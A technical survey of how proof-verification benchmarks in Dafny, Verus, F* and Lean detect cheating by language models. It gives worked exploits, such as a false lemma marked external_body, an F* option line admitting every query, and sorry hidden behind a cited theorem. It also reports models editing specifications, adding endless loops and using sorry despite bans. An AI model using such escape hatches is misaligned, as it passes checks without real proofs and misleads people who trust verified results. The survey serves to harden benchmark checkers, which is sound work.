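The simplest option is `--warn-as-errors`, which makes Dafny treat every warning as an error. Even without it, commands in current versions of Dafny return a failing exit code when there are warnings, unless the user adds `--allow-warnings`. A benchmark that checks the exit code would therefore reject a plain `assume`, but one that searches the output for "0 errors" would not, as the binary search example from DafnyBench showed.

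Either setting also rejects `{:only}`, but both miss `assume {:axiom}`, because `{:axiom}` exists to silence the warning. Both also reject code over warnings that have nothing to do with unproved assumptions. Breen and colleagues found that 49 of their 250 specifications produced warnings about quantifier triggers, the patterns that determine when the solver applies a "for all" statement. Rejecting every warning would have failed those 49 tasks before a model wrote anything, and Breen and colleagues used `--allow-warnings` when they checked that the specifications were well formed. Sorting warnings by file, as MiniF2F-Dafny does, would not have helped, since these warnings came from the task itself. A script would have to sort them by type.

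Another option, `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, warns when a proof depends on assumptions that contradict each other, so it is meant to detect the effect of `assume false` rather than the statement itself. It could also help expose an impossible external contract or a faulty library axiom if a proof relied on one. It wouldn't detect that a model had assumed the hard step of a correct proof, because an assumption that is true but unproved involves no contradiction. Genuine proofs by contradiction also trigger the warning, and Dafny provides the `{:contradiction}` attribute to silence it for them. A benchmark that used this option would also need to control that attribute.

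Dafny's older command line had a more direct remedy, `/noCheating`, which turned assumptions into assertions. Dafny then had to prove each assumed claim and reported an error if it couldn't. This is arguably fairer than banning `assume`, since it penalizes a model only for what remains unproved. It probably wouldn't help with a lemma that has no body, because the text contains no assumption to convert.

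Benchmarks that run their programs can use Dafny's experimental option `--test-assumptions`, which inserts run-time checks for unverified assumptions wherever Dafny can compile them. LiveCodeBench-Pro-Dafny could do so with little extra work, because it already compiles its verified solutions and has test inputs for them. The checks would cover only the test inputs, and they can't help with MiniF2F-Dafny, whose lemmas never run.

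## Verus: external_body, admit and annotations added since

Most of Verus's trusted constructs are Rust attributes, which are annotations written as `#[...]` above a function or type. The most important is `external_body`, which makes Verus assume a function's specification without checking its body. Its effect depends on whether the function is part of the program or the proof.

### Specification, proof and executable code

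Verus divides code into three modes:

| Mode | Purpose | Compiled into the program? |
|---|---|---|
| `spec` | Mathematical definitions that specifications refer to | No |
| `proof` | Lemmas and other proof steps | No |
| `exec` | The program itself | Yes |

A function is executable unless the programmer marks it otherwise. Executable and proof functions can have preconditions and postconditions, while `spec` functions can't. An executable function can call a lemma only inside a `proof` block.

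Verus erases specification and proof code before compilation, so a lemma's only use is to let the verifier assume its postcondition after each call. If the lemma is marked `external_body`, Verus still assumes this but skips the proof, so the postcondition becomes an axiom.

Verus trusts the contract of an executable function marked `external_body` without checking the body. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* gives the example of a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers. The code is correct but has no loop invariants, so Verus accepts it only with the attribute. Callers can then rely on the function to return the right number. A model that put `external_body` on the function it was supposed to verify would get credit for a correct program without a proof.

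The contract can also be false. One of Verus's tests contains a function that is specified to return true but returns false. A second function calls it and asserts that the result is true. The developers intend Verus to accept both functions.

According to Verus' *Attributes*, `external_body` also makes Verus assume, rather than check, that a function marked `atomic` completes in one indivisible step. On a data type, `external_body` adds no assumption by itself, but programmers usually need to assume something about the type to make it useful.

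### The other basic constructs

Verus's developers call `assume` the "evil twin" of `assert`, and an early proof can depend on it heavily. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes how researchers learning Verus verified a doubly linked list by hand and left nine `assume` statements in their first attempt. All nine concerned whether every node was still reachable after a change to the list, which is a large part of a linked list's correctness.

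Unlike `assume`, `admit()` doesn't name a claim, so a reader can't tell from the line itself what is missing.

`external` makes Verus ignore an item altogether. It is usually safer than `external_body`, because Verus reports an error if verified code uses the item. Programmers typically call an `external` function from a wrapper marked `external_body`, and the wrapper then introduces the assumption.

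Trait implementations are an exception. A Rust trait describes something a type can do, and an implementation declares that a particular type can do it. Verus relies on the Rust compiler for some trait checking, and the compiler still uses implementations that Verus ignores. The guide's example is `Send`, the trait for types whose values can safely move between threads. If a programmer declares by hand that a type is `Send`, the compiler accepts code it would otherwise reject. Marking that declaration `external` hides it from Verus but not from the compiler, so the developers advise extra care.

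### A false lemma and a list that names only assume

Suppose a benchmark asks for a verified `max` function, and its denylist contains only `assume`. This solution has a bug, since it always returns x:

```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
proof fn x_is_larger(x: i32, y: i32)
    ensures x >= y,
{
}

fn max(x: i32, y: i32) -> (m: i32)
    ensures
        m >= x,
        m >= y,
        m == x || m == y,
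{
    proof { x_is_larger(x, y); }
    x
}
```

Verus skips the lemma's empty body, so the lemma creates no proof obligation. Inside `max`, calling the lemma lets the verifier assume x ≥ y. The function returns x, so the three postconditions become x ≥ x, x ≥ y, and "x = x or x = y". The first and third are always true, and the second follows from the lemma. Verus reports no errors, although `max(1, 2)` returns 1.

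A scan for `assume` finds nothing, and a comparison of the `requires` and `ensures` clauses passes because the original specification is intact. The helper lemma isn't suspicious in itself.

Without `external_body`, Verus would try to prove x ≥ y for every pair of integers and fail, so adding the attribute to the denylist catches this solution. But Verus also has an `axiom` keyword, which declares a lemma with no body and has the same effect as `external_body`.

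### How the documentation has changed

As of January 2026, the guide's page on trusted components listed `assume`, `external_body`, `external_fn_specification` and `external`, but not `admit` or `axiom`. A benchmark designer might reasonably copy a denylist from that page, and the list would then omit both.

By April 2026, Verus's table of contents listed the `assume_specification` directive, which attaches a contract to an existing library function, for example to state that Rust's `swap` exchanges two values. The May version of the chapter on unverified code uses this directive and doesn't mention `external_fn_specification`. A list copied from the January page would omit `assume_specification`.

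These are the constructs that such a list would most easily miss or misjudge, along with the month by which the guide included them:

| Construct | Effect | Adds an assumption? | In the guide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| `external_fn_specification` | Gives an executable function an unproved contract | Yes | January 2026 |
| `verus_verify(external_body)` | Second spelling of `external_body` | Yes | January 2026 |
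| `Tracked::assume_new` | Supplies a proof-only value, such as permission to use a pointer | Yes, in code that Verus doesn't check | January 2026 |
| `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` | Drops the requirement to prove termination | No, but it removes a check | January 2026 |
| `assume_specification` | Gives an existing function an unproved contract | Yes | April 2026 |
| `external_trait_specification` | Gives every implementation of a trait a contract | Yes | May 2026 |
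| `external_type_specification` | Tells Verus about a type and its fields | Not by itself | May 2026 |
| `assume_termination` | Treats a function as terminating | Yes, but it currently has no effect | May 2026 |

The guide's chapters don't record when each construct was added to the language, so some of these may be much older than the dates suggest. If `assume_specification` existed by January, the page on trusted components was already out of date then.

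`external_trait_specification` is the broadest assumption in the table because its contract covers every implementation of the trait, including future ones in unverified packages. `Tracked::assume_new` is harder to classify because the guide's examples use it only inside functions that `external_body` or `external` already exempts from verification.

The guide's attribute list doesn't solve the problem because it is incomplete. In May 2026 it included `external` and `external_body` but not the two attributes for external types and traits, although the chapter on unverified code described both that month. The list also omits `assume_specification` because it is a directive, not an attribute.

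The search method also affects which constructs are found. A substring search for `assume` finds `assume_specification`, but a whole-word search usually doesn't, because most search tools treat the underscore as part of the word. A search for `external_body` finds both spellings of that attribute, while a search for `verifier::external_body` finds only the older one.

Other parts of the language change quickly too. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) translates models of distributed systems into Verus proof tasks and fixes the verifier at an April 2026 release. It reports that a later version rejects all the tasks before reaching the proof, because the accepted syntax has changed. Fixing the version also means a denylist has to cover only that version of the language.

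### What the 2024 systems checked

*AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system of language-model agents that write Verus proofs, along with the first benchmark for the task, Verus-Bench, which contains 150 small programs with specifications. The system proved 137 of them, compared with 67 for GPT-4o on its own. The paper lists modifying the specification, modifying the code and adding `assume(...)` as examples of cheating, followed by "etc."

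AutoVerus filters out bad candidates with a tool called Lynette, which works on the parsed program. One of the paper's examples shows why the code itself needs protection. A loop adds up an array, but its first pass only sets the total to 0, so it never adds the first element. GPT-4 returned a simpler loop that sets the total to 0 beforehand and then adds every element. This easily missed change produces a different total.

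*AlphaVerus* (2024) presents a system that translates Dafny programs into Verus and searches for repairs when a translation fails. The search gives a higher score to programs with more verified functions and fewer errors, so without a filter it would favour programs that use `assume` to make errors disappear. The system also learns from its successful translations, so later rounds could repeat this cheating. According to Strelbytska and colleagues, AlphaVerus guards against cheating with a rule-based detector and a filtering model.

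Di, Chen and colleagues observed this problem while building VeruSyn, which generates training data for Verus. They warn in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) that without filtering "the model will tend to cheat more and more". A gap in the denylist can therefore affect what a model learns as well as its score.

### Comparing a solution with its task

A benchmark built from larger programs can't ban every trusted construct. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 tasks extracted from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Each task is a single file, averaging about 950 lines, in which the model has to prove one function. The file is annotated so that Verus accepts the specifications of the other functions without proof, and a ban on all such annotations would reject it before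 the model made any changes.

In 460 of the tasks, the trusted functions include lemmas that the original developers used in their own proofs. These lemmas evidently make proofs easier, since when the researchers removed them, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on those tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 71% to 57%. Trusting them is legitimate because people proved them in the original projects, unlike an unproved lemma that a model adds.

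VeruSyn's checker therefore looks for `assume`, `admit`, `assert(false)`, `external_body` and `axiom` in both the original program and the model's version, and rejects the solution if the model added any of them.

`assert(false)` doesn't belong on this list. Verus must prove it like any other assertion, and can do so only if the code is unreachable or the known facts contradict each other. Many proofs by contradiction end with it, and one of Verus's tests checks that the verifier accepts `assert(false)` in a branch that never runs. Banning it rejects some legitimate proofs, though it may occasionally expose a contradictory assumption elsewhere in the file.

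VeruSyn also computes a fingerprint of each function's specification and rejects the solution if any fingerprint has changed. Di and colleagues found that changing the specification was the most common form of cheating, and that smaller models were especially prone to cheat. In one example, a model deleted the word `ensures`, which turned the claims it was supposed to prove into preconditions it could assume. In describing the checker, they don't say how many solutions it rejected. The published algorithm compares only specifications, so it wouldn't catch a change to the executable code, such as GPT-4's rewritten loop.

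Strelbytska and colleagues use a stricter comparison based on Lynette. The solution must preserve all function signatures, `requires` and `ensures` clauses, executable code and `spec` function bodies. This prevents a model from redefining a term used in the specification, which DafnyBench's rule allowed it to do.

Lynette also has what amounts to a small allowlist: a solution may add only `proof` and `spec` items. An `assume_specification` directive is neither, so Lynette should reject it even though it isn't on any of the published lists.

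However, Lynette deliberately ignores what is inside a proof so that models can prove lemmas however they like, which means an `admit()` there would pass. Strelbytska and colleagues therefore added a second check, which ignores comments and rejects any new `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` or `axiom`. They say it flags patterns such as an `admit` imported under a different name and an `assume` inside a macro (Rust code that generates other code), but they don't say how often it flagged them.

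On their own tasks, they restrict the models further by having them return only the body of one proof function, which the evaluation script inserts into the original file. The model therefore can't put an attribute on an existing function or edit a definition. On Verus-Bench, models return the whole file, so the results depend much more on the two checks.

### The --no-cheating mode

The Verus guide's attribute list mentions the command-line mode `--no-cheating` in passing, in an entry on attaching a text note to a claim. Verus includes the note in its error message if the claim fails, and does something similar when `--no-cheating` flags an `assume` statement.

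The mode therefore catches `assume`. The attribute list doesn't specify whether the mode also catches `admit`, `external_body`, `axiom` or `assume_specification`, or when the developers added the mode. As of April 2026, the guide's command-line chapter had a page for only one option, `--record`, which is unrelated. A benchmark designer who relied on the mode's name could end up blocking only one word, like the denylist in the `max` example.

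VeruSyn and TLA-Verus don't mention the mode when describing their anti-cheating checks. If the mode rejects every `external_body`, it would be convenient for small programs but unsuitable for VeruSAGE-Bench, whose files need trusted functions. A script could avoid this problem by rejecting only new findings, as with `dafny audit`, if the mode reports each finding separately.

### Endless loops

Di and colleagues also found a form of cheating that uses no trusted construct. A model had to verify a function that returns the running maximum of a list, and it added an endless loop just before the return statement. At the time, Verus accepted this, as Dafny still does for a loop marked `decreases *`.

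A keyword search would not have caught this reliably, because ordinary programs also use loops. Verus's developers fixed it by changing the language to require a `decreases` clause on every loop. The clause names a quantity that must shrink with each pass, which shows that the loop eventually stops.

The new requirement also broke legitimate proofs. After an incompatible Verus release in fall 2025, Di and colleagues had a language model add the missing clauses to their dataset and update some library names. Of 7.7 million verified programs, 6.9 million remained after the update.

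The `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` attribute still lets a function, a module or a whole package omit the required `decreases` clause, and neither VeruSyn's nor TLA-Verus's published list includes that attribute. Even with the clause, Verus doesn't check that the functions called by an executable function terminate, which is why `assume_termination` currently has no effect.

### Scores based on many attempts

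A gap in a denylist matters more when a model gets many attempts. In one setting, Di and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each task and then up to 500 corrections if all 100 failed. They counted the task as solved if Verus accepted any of these attempts. They defend this by arguing that Verus identifies correct proofs "without false positives", but that holds only if the checker catches every trusted construct.

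Suppose, purely for illustration, that one attempt in a thousand passes because of an unlisted construct. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 600 does so is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. The hardest tasks are the most exposed, since the model gets the extra 500 attempts only on tasks it has already failed 100 times. Di and colleagues' model solved 83% of Verus-Bench in this setting, and 33% with one initial attempt and five corrections. Most of that difference may well come from real proofs, but the higher score depends more on the checker.

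The best recent result on Verus-Bench depends less on repeated sampling. Strelbytska and colleagues gave each model three independent samples per task, with up to ten rounds of verification in each. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.3% of the tasks, and its success rate for individual samples was also 99.3%. That figure could be badly wrong only if the model routinely used a forbidden construct that the checks missed.

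## F*: admit, assume and options that switch off proof

One option line near the top of an F* file can make the verifier accept everything below it without proof. F* also has keywords for assuming individual claims, and its developers teach people to use both while a proof is unfinished. Microsoft researchers' F* benchmark bans `admit` and `assume`, but their paper doesn't name any options.

### Specifications as types

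An F* function's type is its specification. For example, the type `x:int{x >= 0}` covers only non-negative integers. If a function has this return type, F* must prove that its result is never negative, using Z3 for whatever its type checker can't settle. A lemma is a function whose type states a claim and whose body is the proof.

F* types also cover termination. F* must prove that a total function finishes on every input, and functions that might run forever have a different kind of type. If a benchmark fixes the type as total, a model can't pass the verifier with an endless loop alone, as it can in Dafny with `decreases *`.

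### admit, assume and assumed declarations

`admit ()` and `assume` appear inside definitions. Outside definitions, `assume val` declares a function with a type but no body. It can also declare a lemma without a proof, which makes the lemma an axiom. `assume new type` declares a type without defining it. One file in Microsoft's *FStarDataSet V2*, a collection of F* code for training and testing models, uses `assume new type` for two types from F*'s own proof automation. The compiler presumably supplies the real definitions, which would make this use legitimate.

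An `admit ()` can make more provable than the programmer intended. The F* wiki's *Sliding admit verification style* describes a function f whose whole body is `admit ()`. F* passes Z3 an equation stating that f(x) equals `admit ()` for every x, so a programmer can prove that f returns the same value for every input. The page recommends `assume val` instead, because Z3 then has no information about how f computes its result.

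This could make a harmless placeholder contradictory. Suppose the type of f requires it to return an integer larger than its input, as a function that adds 1 does. If Z3 also treats f as always returning the same number c, then f(c) must be both equal to c and larger than c. Later proofs that use f would be worthless, like those after an `assume false` in Dafny. A benchmark designer who needs placeholders in F* files should therefore prefer `assume val`.

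### An option line that replaces the proof

This part of an F* file contains a false lemma:

```fstar
#set-options "--admit_smt_queries true"
let rec sum (n:nat) : nat = if n = 0 then 0 else n + sum (n - 1)
let rec sum_bound (n:nat) : Lemma (sum n <= n + n)
  = if n = 0 then () else sum_bound (n - 1)
```

The last two lines look like an ordinary proof by induction, which handles n = 0 and then uses the claim for n − 1. The claim that the numbers from 1 to n add up to at most 2n is true up to n = 3 but fails at n = 4, where the sum is 10. The option in the first line makes F* accept every query it would normally send to Z3, so nothing checks the induction step. Without that line, F* would reject the lemma.

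The F* wiki's *Pragmas (#set options, #reset options)* lists `admit_smt_queries` and `lax` among the options a file can set for itself. Under `lax`, F* checks that the basic types fit together but skips the proofs.

`#set-options` overrides command-line options. A benchmark that starts F* with strict settings can therefore lose them partway through a file, unless they are among the many options that F* accepts only on the command line.

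Programmers can also limit an option to part of a file with `#push-options`, which changes the settings until a matching `#pop-options` restores them. A file could contain a hundred real proofs and, between those two lines, one unproved lemma.

Banning all option lines would reject valid solutions. The F* wiki gives an example that raises Z3's resource limit for one difficult function and then restores the old limit. The higher limit lets Z3 search longer for a proof and adds no assumption. A source scan therefore must check which options each line sets.

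| Construct | What F* accepts without proof | Does it contain `admit` or `assume`? |
|---|---|---|
| `admit ()` | Whatever remains to prove at that point | Yes |
| `assume` | One stated claim | Yes |
| `assume val` | A function or lemma with no body | Yes |
| `assume new type` | The existence of a type with no definition | Yes |
| `admit_smt_queries` | Every query meant for Z3 | Only inside a longer word |
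| `lax` | Every proof in the part of the file it covers | No |

A substring search for `admit` and `assume` finds everything in the table except `lax`. A whole-word search usually also misses `admit_smt_queries`, because it treats the underscores as part of the word.

F*'s options change over time. An apparently earlier revision of the F* wiki page includes `z3timeout`, `cardinality` and `inline_arith`, which are missing from the June 2019 revision. Both include `lax` and `admit_smt_queries`. The later revision links to the compiler's source code for the full list, and according to the wiki's home page, its pages may be out of date. A build log from OCaml (2026) records the installation of an F* release from March 2026, nearly seven years after the 2019 revision. Anyone writing a denylist should start from the source code of the F* version that the benchmark runs.

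### Using admit to find an error

Z3 may report the errors in an F* function out of order. A programmer whose postcondition fails might add an `assert` halfway through and still see only the postcondition error. The F* wiki warns that this doesn't mean the assertion holds, because the translation for Z3 doesn't preserve the order of the checks.

The wiki's remedy is to put an `admit ()` early in the function and move it down step by step. Suppose a function `encode` calls `pad`, then `split`, then `join`, and each of these has a precondition. The programmer starts with this:

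```fstar
let encode msg =
  let padded = pad msg in
  admit ()
```

F* still has to prove the precondition of `pad`, but it accepts everything after the `admit ()`. If this version verifies, the programmer adds the call to `split` and moves the `admit ()` below it. If F* then reports an error, the new call is the likely cause. The programmer can also put part of the postcondition in an `assert` just above the `admit ()` to test whether it already holds there. The programmer repeats these steps until the `admit ()` reaches the bottom of the function, then deletes it.

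`lax` saves time in a similar way. The wiki suggests turning it on at the start of a long file, where the proofs are known to work, and off just before the part that needs attention. It also suggests using `lax` to mark progress while repairing a file that a change elsewhere has broken.

People who follow this advice produce many intermediate versions with an `admit ()` or a `lax` line. Some of these probably end up in public repositories and then in language models' training data. A model that leaves an `admit ()` at the end of a function may be reproducing a normal stage of F* work. It is unclear how common such code is in training data, and finished libraries should contain fewer of these constructs than working copies.

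### FStarDataSet and its checker

*Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming* (Chakraborty, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) introduced FStarDataSet, which contains 32,054 definitions from eight open-source projects. Much of the data set is production code, including a cryptographic library whose code Linux and Firefox use. A model receives a type and must write a definition that F* accepts as having that type. The data set excludes proofs that Z3 completes without help, so unlike DafnyBench, it avoids tasks that need no work from the model.

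They accept a definition if it type-checks in their harness, a program that loads the surrounding code into F* and then submits one definition at a time. They first ran the harness on the original definitions and used only the 90% that it could verify in isolation.

The harness also has to reject solutions that use "escape hatches such as admit or assume". The paper doesn't give a complete list of these constructs or explain how the harness detects them. It does explain that a missing check is easy to overlook because it only lets wrong solutions pass and never makes a correct one fail, so no unexpected error reveals it.

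A ban matters more here than in DafnyBench because the model writes the entire definition. Without one, a model that output `admit ()` for every task would probably pass nearly all of them.

Chakraborty and colleagues put most of their effort into preventing another leak, which no denylist would have caught because it involves no trusted construct. The tasks come from existing libraries, so the compiled library already contains each answer. A model asked to prove a lemma could cite the library's own copy of it. Even if the model didn't cite the copy, Z3 could use it as a known fact. They added a feature to F* that loads a compiled file only up to the definition under test, so the model has exactly what the original programmer had.

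Neither the repository for FStarLang's *fstar_dataset* nor the instructions for Microsoft's *FStarDataSet-V2* list any forbidden constructs. The *fstar_dataset* checking script is `fstar_harness.py`, so the exact rule is whatever that script rejects. For *FStarDataSet-V2*, users are instructed to run the checker from a particular release, with F* and Z3 included.

Options should be easy to handle in this benchmark because the data set stores the solver settings for each definition. F* records these settings when a user builds a project with `--record_options`. The harness can supply them, so a model has little reason to write an option line. Rejecting every answer that contains one would exclude few legitimate solutions, although a new proof might occasionally need a higher resource limit than the original. The paper doesn't specify what the harness does with such lines.

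### Scores on FStarDataSet

Chakraborty and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of a model's attempts passes. They tested models on projects that also appear in the training data and on two that don't. The table gives the main results for the first version of the data set:

| Model | Familiar projects, 1 attempt | Familiar projects, 10 attempts | New projects, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
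| GPT-3.5 | 13.5% | 29.8% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 19.4% | 36.4% | 28.5% |
| Phi-2, fine-tuned | 17.3% | 31.1% | 21.0% |
| StarCoder, fine-tuned | 28.0% | 44.0% | 32.9% |

The fine-tuned models were trained further on F* definitions from the data set. After this training, StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4, but the comparison limited every model to short prompts. On a sample of 100 tasks, StarCoder solved 45 and GPT-4 solved 37 with the short prompt, but GPT-4 solved 50 with a longer one.

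The models did best on definitions with simple types and worst on proofs. This is mild evidence that the harness caught most uses of `admit`, since `admit ()` is as easy to write for a hard proof as for a simple function. If many answers using it had passed, the gap between easy and hard tasks would probably have been smaller. The errors also suggest this, since most of the failed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained invalid syntax or nonexistent names, and `admit ()` would have avoided both.

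Simple types have a different weakness, which is that a model can satisfy them without cheating and still write a program that nobody would want. The type `nat -> nat` accepts any total function from natural numbers to natural numbers, including one that always returns 42. The researchers acknowledge that a person may still need to inspect these solutions, whereas any definition of the right type is acceptable for a proof.

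The second version of the data set has 54,404 definitions from 12 projects. With ten attempts per task, fine-tuned StarCoder solved 56.1% of the tasks from familiar projects and 58.1% of those from new ones. These scores aren't directly comparable with the first version's, because the researchers also improved the search for related examples to put in the prompt. The definitions are shorter on average too, and 44.3% of those from new projects have simple types.

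All of these models are much weaker than the ones that Breen and colleagues or Strelbytska and colleagues tested in 2026. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would solve an F* task or resort to `admit` when stuck.

### Reporting every assumption

F*'s developers now promote a coding agent, Proof Copilot, on the project's home page, *A proof-oriented language & verification framework*. The agent works with F* and with Pulse, a language embedded in F* for programs that change memory or run in parallel. The user chooses the goal and reviews the specification, the agent writes the code and proofs, and F* checks them.

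The option recommended in F*'s chapter on AI agents resembles Verus's `--no-cheating` mode and would catch an `assume` or `admit` left in the agent's file. But it might not report `lax` or `admit_smt_queries`, which switch off proofs without adding either construct to the code.

It also matters whether a file can turn the reporting off. The reporting option isn't in the wiki's 2019 list of settings that a file can change. Either the option is newer than the list or F* accepts it only on the command line, which would suit a benchmark better because a solution couldn't override it. A benchmark designer could test both points by running the `sum_bound` example with the reporting option on, then again after adding a line to the file that tries to turn it off.

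## Lean: sorry, banned words and the axiom report

Lean's axiom report covers most of what denylists for the other three languages try to cover. Its main weakness for verified code is that it describes only the proof, and the program that runs can differ from the one in the proof.

### How sorry spreads

This Lean file contains an incorrect function that always returns its first input:

```lean
def larger (x y : Int) : Int := x

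theorem larger_ge_right (x y : Int) : larger x y ≥ y := by
  sorry

theorem larger_ge_both (x y : Int) :
    larger x y ≥ x ∧ larger x y ≥ y :=
  ⟨Int.le_refl x, larger_ge_right x y⟩
```

The first theorem is false, and Lean accepts it with the usual `sorry` warning. The second is also false, but its proof contains no `sorry` and only cites the first theorem. Lean gives no `sorry` warning for it, and the editor shows the double blue check marks that normally mean a theorem is proved.

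The axiom report for `larger_ge_both` still lists `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the same axiom appears if a proof is incomplete for another reason, such as a failed step.

The axiom report is also more dependable than the `sorry` warning. Lean's *Axioms* describes a testing command, `#guard_msgs`, that captures another command's messages and can discard the warning. Discarding the warning doesn't remove the axiom from the proof.

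### The three permitted axioms

These are the three standard axioms that ordinary Lean mathematics uses:

| Axiom | What it provides |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Two propositions that imply each other are equal |
| `Quot.sound` | Related values become equal in a quotient, a type that merges related values |
| `Classical.choice` | A member of any type that has at least one |

Programmers rarely invoke these axioms by name. One of the manual's examples is a function that returns the next odd number, and its short automated proof relies on three axioms. An allowlist of these three rejects any axiom that a model declares, whatever its name.

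Some tasks legitimately need additional axioms. Rute (2025) points out in *A better Lean checker* that some problems in the CombiBench benchmark use axioms. Axiom Math's proof checker has an option that lets a solution use the axioms declared in the task's statement, as long as the solution redeclares them with the same names and types.

### native_decide and the compiler

Lean can settle some claims by calculation, for example that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The `decide` tactic (a command that builds a proof) does the calculation within Lean's logic, which can be slow. `native_decide` compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and accepts the answer.

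This adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, and the code it substitutes for Lean definitions. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objects that this means trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". External proof checkers can't confirm the results, because they don't have access to the compiler.

Up to version 4.28, the axiom report for a `native_decide` proof listed `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. The first turned the result of a compiled calculation into a proof. The second was trivially true and only marked that the proof depended on the compiler.

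Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a different method in February 2026, and it took effect with version 4.29.0 on March 27. The tactic now runs the calculation and, if the answer is true, adds an axiom that asserts this one result. Breitner's example uses `bv_decide`, a related tactic for fixed-width integers:

| Lean version | Axioms reported besides the usual three |
|---|---|
| Up to 4.28 | `Lean.ofReduceBool`, `Lean.trustCompiler` |
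| 4.29.0 and later | `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` |

Lean generates the new axiom's name from the theorem and the tactic, so each calculation gets its own axiom. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026), the axiom report for such proofs no longer shows `Lean.trustCompiler`.

An allowlist of the three standard axioms needs no update, because it rejects both the old names and the new ones. A denylist containing only the two old names fails from 4.29.0 onward, because it accepts every `native_decide` proof. A checker that permitted native calculation by listing the old names now rejects proofs it was designed to accept. Axiom Math's checker has a separate option that permits the axioms generated by `bv_decide` in Lean 4.29.0 and later.

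The permitted list for Mathlib's daily check with Nanoda, an independent proof checker, also included one of the old names, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Hanson (2026) noticed this in January, in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?* The list didn't include `Lean.ofReduceBool`, so the check would still have caught a `native_decide` proof.

The documentation was updated more slowly than the language. In the 4.29.0 edition of the Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof* still stated that every native calculation appears in the axiom report as `Lean.trustCompiler`. A later edition explains the new method at the end of the chapter, but its instructions for reading the report still associate native evaluation with the old name and describe any unfamiliar axiom as a custom one. A denylist based on those instructions would have the wrong names.

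### A checker with 19 banned words

*zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026) describes a benchmark of 297 mathematical conjectures that Google DeepMind had stated in Lean and labeled as unsolved. A proof had to compile with warnings treated as errors, contain none of 19 banned words, and pass a check of its axiom report. The post names three of the words: `sorry`, `admit` (which does the same thing as `sorry`) and `native_decide`. These checks would work equally well on proofs about programs.

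| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings as errors | A `sorry` in the submitted file | Custom axioms and native calculations |
| Banned words | Any listed word | Other spellings of the same construct |
| Axiom report | `sorry` in any cited theorem, custom axioms, native calculations | A changed theorem statement |

If the checker permits only the standard axioms, the axiom report makes banning the three named words redundant, but Hatfield's post doesn't specify which axioms are permitted. A word list is also easier to get wrong than an axiom check. For example, Lean's manual gives `decide +native` as another way to request a native calculation, and a search for `native_decide` doesn't find it. Rute recalls occasional posts from AI developers who were surprised to learn that `sorry` has synonyms.

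As in Dafny, treating warnings as errors can reject valid proofs, for example because of an unused variable like `y` in the `larger` function above.

Hatfield ran Gemini 3 Flash on all 297 problems, and one proof passed, for Green's Problem 24. The model took 178 seconds. Paul Lezeau replied that the theorem was a trivial upper bound already in the literature, not the open problem itself, and that the DeepMind collection had wrongly tagged it as open. Hatfield agreed to withdraw the claim and remove the problem, which left no solved conjectures. Nobody suggested that the proof was invalid, so a stricter checker would not have caught the error.

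Other replies concerned the name "zero-trust". Adomas Baliuka wrote that Lean code can appear to prove a theorem without actually proving it, in ways these checks would miss. Baliuka didn't know of any language model that had cheated on a benchmark this way, but expected that some might, especially after training with direct feedback from Lean. Johan Commelin recommended Comparator, a tool that checks a solution against a trusted copy of the theorem statement. Hatfield accepted the criticism and planned to add Comparator to the next version, because the existing checks didn't protect the statement or the definitions behind it.

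Rute gives a simple example of that weakness. If a file locally redefines `+` on natural numbers to mean multiplication, Lean will correctly prove a theorem displayed as `1 + 0 = 0` without `sorry` or a custom axiom.

### VERINA's ban on sorry

Benchmarks for verified Lean code have mostly used simpler rules than Hatfield's. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents 189 programming tasks, each with a description, code, a specification and tests. For the proof task, the model receives the code and specification and has to prove that the code satisfies the specification.

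The prompt includes the instruction "DO NOT use cheat codes like 'sorry'". Lean then compiles each proof, and the evaluation rejects any that contain placeholders. Ye and colleagues don't explain whether the filter searches the text or checks Lean's warnings, and they don't mention an axiom report when describing the proof check. The model can also write helper definitions and lemmas. A custom axiom among them would compile without a placeholder, so the published rule wouldn't clearly exclude it.

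Banning `sorry` throughout the evaluation files would be impractical. VERINA's own test code uses it in place of a proof that an input meets the precondition, since the tests only need to run the function.

OpenAI's o3 did best among the general-purpose models, proving 4.9% of the tasks in one attempt. Goedel Prover V2, a model specialized in Lean proofs, reached 11.2%. The highest score with up to 64 rounds of feedback was 20.1%.

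Ye and colleagues also report how often models used forbidden constructs, which none of the Dafny benchmarks did. With up to 64 rounds of feedback, "cheat codes" such as `sorry` accounted for 48.5% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 28.3% of o4-mini's. If those percentages count tasks and the files were otherwise valid, the filter kept Claude Sonnet 3.7 from getting credit for at least 39% of the benchmark, nearly twice the highest genuine score.

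The models used `sorry` even though the prompt banned it. Ye and colleagues interpret this as an acknowledgment that the model couldn't complete the task. The models are from early 2025, so the percentages may be very different for current ones.

### CLEVER's two proofs

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 problems from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The model first writes a specification from the problem description and proves it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the human-written specification. The model succeeds only if Lean's type checker verifies both proofs.

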